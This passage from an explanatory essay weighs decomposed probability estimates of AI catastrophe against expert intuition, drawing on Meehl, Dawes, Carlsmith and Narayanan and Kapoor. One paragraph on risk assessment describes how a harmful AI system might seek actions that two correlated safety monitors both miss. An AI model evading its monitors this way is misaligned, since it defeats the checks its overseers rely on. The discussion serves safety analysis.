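where E is an average and cov is the covariance, which is positive if *x* and *y* tend to be high together. When the steps are independent the covariance is zero, and widening the distributions doesn't change the average. In the two-step example, mixing the respondents' answers gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Keeping each person's answers together adds a covariance of 0.16, for a total of 0.41.

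The effect reverses when the question is about survival instead of catastrophe. Suppose survival requires two things to go right, each with a chance of either 10 or 90 percent. The median chance of survival is then 9 percent, so the median risk is 91 percent, although the average risk is 75 percent. Uncertainty can't make the world both safer and more dangerous, so the article calls the apparent change in risk an illusion.

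Froolow borrowed the method from a 2018 paper on why nobody has detected alien civilizations, where it works. That paper estimates the probability that there are no other civilizations in the galaxy. If a coin flip decides whether there are none or 10 billion, the average is 5 billion, but there is still a 50 percent chance of none. For AI risk, the quantity of interest is already a probability, so the average is the right number to use.

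The reviewers' apparent beliefs depend heavily on how their answers are summarized, so anyone who quotes "the experts' estimate" from this group has to say which summary they mean. The article gives the reviewers' median as 9.15 percent. The median of the overall estimates they stated is only about 3 percent, so the higher figure is probably the product of their median answers to the six steps, which is between 8 and 10 percent depending on how missing answers are treated. The average of their stated estimates is about 17 percent, because two of them were above 60 percent. The median of the model's combined distribution is below 1 percent.

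Users can also give some reviewers more weight than others and mix in arguments that don't use the six steps, such as the argument that humans dominate other species because of their intelligence and could lose that position to something more intelligent. A user who trusts the six steps three times as much as these broader arguments enters a weight of 3. In the Analytica model, the computer combines the probabilities and weights, but people judge what they should be. Cooke and his colleagues, by contrast, could weight experts by past performance because they had questions with known answers.

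### Narrower harms with measurable parts

Estimates for narrower harms can rely less on judgment. AI-assisted cyberattack is a good candidate, because attacks happen every year and victims often record their losses. In this invented example, an analyst estimates one year's losses from a particular kind of attack:

| Input | Without AI | With AI | Source of the AI figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups attempting attacks | 200 | 250 | Judgment |
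| Attempts per group | 50 | 50 | Assumed not to change |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% | Test result, applied to real attacks |
| Average loss per success | $1 million | $1 million | Assumed not to change |
| **Total loss** | **$200 million** | **$375 million** | |

The figures without AI could come from incident reports and insurance claims. To estimate AI's effect on the success rate, researchers could give some volunteers an AI system and compare them with others working without one. If the AI group completes one and a half times as many test attacks, the analyst might raise the real success rate from 2 to 3 percent. The analyst has to judge how much of this measured improvement would carry over to real companies, because real defenders respond and may have AI of their own. If only half of it carried over, the total would be about $313 million. If AI doubled the number of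 groups, the total would be $600 million.

After a year, the analyst can check this estimate by comparing the predicted losses with the recorded ones, and can check each input separately to see which was wrong. The records would be imperfect, since some victims don't report attacks and investigators can't always tell whether an attacker used AI. Still, several years of data would allow the analyst to replace judged inputs with fitted ones, which would move the model toward statistical prediction. The analyst can't do this with Carlsmith's steps. A good record on ordinary attacks would also be weak evidence of how well the model predicts a rare attack thousands of times worse.

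Probabilistic risk assessment, the method engineers use for reactors, could be adapted to AI. An event tree might start with an AI system attempting something harmful and branch at each safeguard. If two monitoring programs watch the system, testers can plant harmful actions and count how many each program misses. If each misses 5 percent and their failures are independent, 0.25 percent will get past both. But if the second misses a fifth of what gets past the first, the figure is 1 percent. Monitors built from the same model could easily miss the same actions, which would be a common-cause failure.

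Testers can measure that overlap only for the harmful actions they thought to plant. An attacker, or the kind of system Carlsmith worries about, might look for actions that both monitors miss, and the 1 percent measured in testing would then be far too low.

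## The dispute over applying these findings to AI risk

Few people have argued outright that Meehl's findings justify multiplying judged probabilities to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. Carlsmith's main reason for putting numbers on his six steps, for example, was that numbers make disagreement more productive. The argument is mostly implicit in writing on forecasting and AI risk, where different people assert different parts of it. Put together, it goes like this:

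1. Wherever researchers have compared the two, explicit combination has predicted at least as well as intuition.
2. This advantage doesn't require weights fitted to outcomes.
3. Estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe is a problem of the same kind.
4. People should therefore trust decomposed estimates of that risk more than overall impressions.

### Who asserts which part

The first premise is the easiest to find. *Statistical Prediction Rules Out-Perform Expert Human Judgments*, a post by the user lukeprog on the forum LessWrong, describes 60 years of research in which simple formulas predicted at least as well as experts who had the same evidence. The philosophers Bishop and Trout call this the "Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling" in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*.

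Both versions are narrower than the premise. Bishop and Trout limit their rule to problems of social prediction, and lukeprog recommends a formula only when a reliable one exists. One of Bishop and Trout's examples is a formula that accounts for 83 percent of the variation in the auction prices of mature Bordeaux wines and does better than expert tasters. Researchers needed auction results to establish this.

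*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a paper on turning experts' criteria into formal procedures, draws the wider lesson from Meehl's work that expertise is most reliable when people translate it into explicit, structured procedures. This goes further than the evidence from offender assessments, where rating the items on a checklist helped very little unless someone also added up the ratings.

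Dawes's improper models support the second premise, and Grove and Meehl come close to endorsing it. To clinicians who object that they have no formula for their own patients, Grove and Meehl suggest building one with the Delphi method, in which experts give their opinions, learn what the others think and revise. They expect a formula based on the clinicians' pooled judgments to do at least as well as the clinicians and probably somewhat better. But they have in mind a clinic that sees hundreds of patients, and they want someone to count the hits and misses. *Plus and minus takes the prize*, a newsletter that recommends simple arithmetic models based on Meehl's book, also recommends calibrating them against some historical data.

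The third premise has the fewest explicit defenders. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five predictions about AI, including those of the 1956 Dartmouth conference and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In a forum post about the paper, Stuart Armstrong lists "the superiority of models over expert judgement" among the principles the cases illustrate. The paper found that experts are poor at predicting when AI will reach a given level. That is a reason to distrust experts, but it doesn't show that a model built from their opinions would do better.

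People who build risk models for AI usually give a more modest reason for their method. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks risk scenarios into parameters and asks experts for a best guess and a range for each, because the link between an AI system's capabilities and the resulting harm is too complex to calculate directly. This reason doesn't depend on Meehl's comparisons.

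### Meehl's limits

Meehl limited the scope of his result. In a 1957 paper, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, he answered that people will mostly use their heads, because most problems have no formula. When a formula exists and someone disagrees with it about a case, he argued, they should overrule it only if their reason is about as clear as a broken leg.

If "formula" is read narrowly, AI catastrophe is one of the problems without one, because multiplying people's probability judgments together doesn't count as a formula when the method is untested. A defender of the method can answer that the formula Grove and Meehl recommend for pooling judgments would also be based only on opinion at first.

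Recht notes that Meehl also thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe by a certain date is a yes-or-no question, but how it might happen is an open-ended one. A forecaster has to work out possible answers to the open-ended question before there are any probabilities to multiply, and research on combining cues offers little help with that step.

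### The case against using the numbers in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on any published probability of human extinction from AI. A forecaster can try to convince a skeptic with similar past events, a trustworthy model or a good forecasting record, but Narayanan and Kapoor think all three are missing for AI extinction.

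Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers, a group statisticians call a *reference class*. Narayanan and Kapoor think such an estimate might vary by 20 percent depending on which drivers the insurer counts. Political events are harder to estimate this way, but Tetlock has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro, which looked unique in 2015, belonged to several reference classes, including failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree but think extinction from AI is far more unusual. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps show whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

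A good model can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor think this works only because an asteroid is a purely physical system, whereas the unknowns about AI concern technological progress and governance.

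They don't discuss the reactor studies, which are a middle case. Rasmussen's estimate had to account for human error as well as physics, and it may still have been about right for American reactors. But it drew on failure records, which don't exist for most of the steps to an AI catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good record on other questions would help. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1 percent. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, so this flaw rarely changes a forecast. They calculate that detecting it would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic scoring rule and a trillion with the Brier score.

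Those figures assume that the two forecasters predict different events, so luck in the questions outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, as people in a tournament can, their scores differ only on events with a true probability below 1 percent. About 100,000 questions are then enough with either score, and only about 1,000 of them concern such unlikely events. A researcher could therefore detect people who overestimate rare events with far fewer questions by asking mainly about such events, such as a large earthquake in a given region next week. The harder problem, which Narayanan and Kapoor also raise, is that skill at predicting earthquakes or elections may not carry over to AI.

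Without one of these justifications, they argue, a probability is a guess, and the guesses vary enormously. Their main example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another and still gave very different probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100:

| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
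|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the participants' written explanations didn't use quantitative models, so the spread in their answers is little evidence about whether breaking the question into steps would reduce disagreement. Carlsmith's reviewers did use steps, and their answers were even further apart.

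Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the estimates are also too high. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They add that the logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that happens, which encourages forecasters to report the higher end of their range.

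The point about scoring is weaker than the one about selection. A forecaster who thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.01 percent gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5 percent. The average is also the right answer for someone who wants a single probability, so reporting it doesn't exaggerate the risk, even though it is far above the low figure.

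Most of this case is about whether to use a number at all. It gives no reason to prefer an estimate based on an overall impression to one made by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence, and someone who lists six steps has explained more than someone who just says 5 percent. They don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events, and they allow that forecasts of AI extinction could become reliable one day, though they don't expect it.

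### Allport, Hill and unique events

Defenders of decomposed estimates can reply that if AI catastrophe is too unusual to estimate with arithmetic, it is also too unusual to estimate by intuition. Psychologists and doctors had the same dispute decades ago over predictions about individual people.

Allport thought that the delinquent from a broken home was either 100 percent certain to reoffend or 100 percent certain not to, and that someone who knew all the causes at work in his life could predict which. Hill called the medical version of this objection the most frequent and most foolish criticism of statistics. He pointed out that doctors also rely on past cases, whether two or three or twenty.

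By Hill's reasoning, anyone who dismisses a calculated AI risk of 6 percent as baseless, and relies instead on a feeling that the risk is negligible or that disaster is nearly certain, needs a basis for that feeling too.

Grove and Meehl similarly argue that probabilities matter even for events that happen only once. In their example, a dictator forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette and offers him two revolvers, one with five of its six chambers loaded and the other with one. The prisoner will pull the trigger only once, but nobody would say that his choice of revolver doesn't matter. They add that almost every event is unique when described fully, and that all explosions obey the laws of chemistry even though no two are the same.

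These replies show that a probability can be meaningful for a single event, but not that anyone can find the right probability for an AI catastrophe. Hill could assume there were earlier patients to learn from, and the prisoner knows how many chambers are loaded. If nobody has either kind of information about an AI catastrophe, its uniqueness is a reason to doubt the formula and the expert equally. A forecaster in that position might do better to use both a formula and expert judgment, and to treat a large gap between the two estimates as a sign that at least one is badly wrong.

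### What people can correct without outcomes

People can also inspect and correct explicit steps even if nobody can check the total against outcomes, and this advantage doesn't depend on Meehl's comparisons. In the invented estimate of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, suppose new tests convince the forecaster to raise the middle figure, the chance that powerful AI systems pursue aims their makers didn't intend, from 0.4 to 0.6. The total then rises from 6 to 9 percent. Anyone who disagrees can say whether they doubt the tests or the forecaster's reading of them. Someone with only an overall impression has no clear way to decide how much the tests should change it.

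*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends this kind of revision, starting with expert judgment and updating it with Bayes' rule as evaluations of new AI systems come in. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) proposes ways to check estimates that can't be compared with an outcome. It uses language models as the expert panel and tests whether their estimates respond to relevant evidence, correctly predict related quantities that researchers can verify, and agree with human experts' estimates. It also examines whether the models' reasoning engages with the problem. Most of the tests concern AI-assisted cyberattacks, for which published benchmarks of hacking ability provide some quantities to check estimates against.

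Checks like these are better at exposing a bad estimate than at confirming a good one. If a probability stays the same when the evidence changes, it probably isn't very useful. But an estimate can move in the right direction and match the experts' estimates, and still be ten times too high if theirs are too.

Dawes and colleagues also argue that formulas are easier to correct than intuition, but the corrections they describe use outcomes. In one example, a statistician predicted students' performance at 82 law schools from college grades and admission test scores, with separate weights for each school. New students' results were needed to show that moving each school's weights part of the way toward the average for all the schools generally improved the predictions.

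They also warn that explaining an event is different from predicting one. After an event, people can usually find causes that seem to account for it, and they overlook the times when the same causes led to something else. Readers of a chain of steps toward an AI catastrophe could make a similar mistake. They can check fairly easily whether each step makes sense, but it is much harder to know how often a plausible step fails to happen.

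### How closely AI risk resembles the tested problems

Dawes's formulas required someone to know whether each cue should raise or lower the prediction. An AI risk estimate that multiplies the probabilities of a chain of necessary steps partly meets this requirement, since raising the probability of any step raises the product. But people disagree about whether some of the evidence should raise or lower the probability of a given step.

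It is also hard to say which cases are comparable. Grove and Meehl admit this is a real problem even with plenty of data. An insurer estimating the chance that Meehl, then 75, would die within a year could have used the records of white men his age, of those who also had his heart-valve damage, or of those who also walked five miles a day. Each group would have given a different and equally correct rate. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group with enough cases for a stable rate. For AI systems that outperform people at nearly everything, the narrowest group is empty. Broader groups, such as all powerful new technologies, have plenty of cases, but those cases lack the feature that worries people.

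Splitting the question into steps helps with some of this. Companies have often had to decide whether to release a profitable but risky product, so a forecaster has precedents for the parts of Carlsmith's argument about incentives and deployment. But humanity has never permanently lost power to machines, and one step without precedent can make the final estimate very uncertain. If a forecaster knows the probability of every other step exactly but can only place this one between 1 and 50 percent, the highest possible estimate is 50 times the lowest.

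Most of the successful formulas added cues, while Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of steps. But the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so on a log scale a chain of steps is an equal-weight sum, much like the ones Dawes tested. This gives defenders a good argument for using chains to *compare* risks. Suppose a forecaster breaks ten different threats into three steps each and overestimates every probability by 25 percent. Each product is then about twice what it should be, because 1.25³ is 1.95, but the ten threats are still in the right order.

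The same error is serious for someone who wants the probability of a single threat, but it would have made no difference in Dawes's studies, which measured accuracy by correlation. The cues in those studies could also partly substitute for one another. Grades and test scores both reflect ability, so sound grades limited the effect of a misleading test score. In a chain, accurate estimates of the other steps don't make up for a bad one.

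### Better than intuition and accurate enough to act on

Even if decomposed estimates of AI risk are better than impressions, they may not be accurate enough to use. In the Pennsylvania parole study, the formula easily beat the interviewers, but its validity was only 0.22. Squaring the validity gives the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for, so the formula accounted for about 5 percent. Dawes and colleagues note that in most of the studies they discuss, even the best statistical models seem to reach only 0.3 or 0.4, or 9 to 16 percent of the variation. A parole board that has to choose some prisoners over others should still use the better method, however weak, but a government deciding whether a risk justifies a costly law needs a figure that is roughly right.

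How accurate a risk estimate has to be depends on the decision. Suppose a law is justified only if the risk of catastrophe is above 1 percent. An estimate of 6 percent doesn't establish that the law is justified if it could be ten times too high, because the real risk might be 0.6 percent. A less burdensome law that is justified at 0.1 percent would be justified in both cases. Narayanan and Kapoor favor measures that make sense across a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restricting AI development, partly because they think a democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

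Aryeh Englander, commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, replied that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions would probably increase the risk, and it is hard to see how they can be confident of that if the risk is so difficult to estimate. Englander asks whether policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on the people who want restrictions. That is a reasonable position about liberty, but it doesn't make a low estimate more accurate than a high one.

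Grove and Meehl point out that doing nothing is also an action, and that people choose it based on what they expect to happen. A government that leaves AI development alone is acting as if the risk is below some level, even if no one has written that level down. This is a strong reason to use even a rough estimate, since an unstated one is harder to criticize.

People may trust a written number more than they should. Narayanan and Kapoor describe experts turning vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague impressions. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower.

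Another commenter on the essay argues that a low risk estimate, even an accurate one, may not be a reason to stop taking precautions. If people could certainly deflect any dangerous asteroid, the risk from asteroids would be close to zero, but only because of preparations that they would need to keep up. An estimate of AI risk also includes guesses about precautions. The commenter doubts that anyone can define what the risk would be without them, since companies make their AI systems controllable partly in order to sell them.

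Estimating the steps separately is useful even when the total risk is uncertain. In the invented estimate, the probability that people fail to stop the harmful systems is 0.3. A law that lowered this to 0.2 and left the other steps unchanged would remove a third of the risk, whether the total is 6 percent or 0.6 percent. Someone still has to judge the law's effect on that step. The result is enough to compare the law with an alternative, but not to decide whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.
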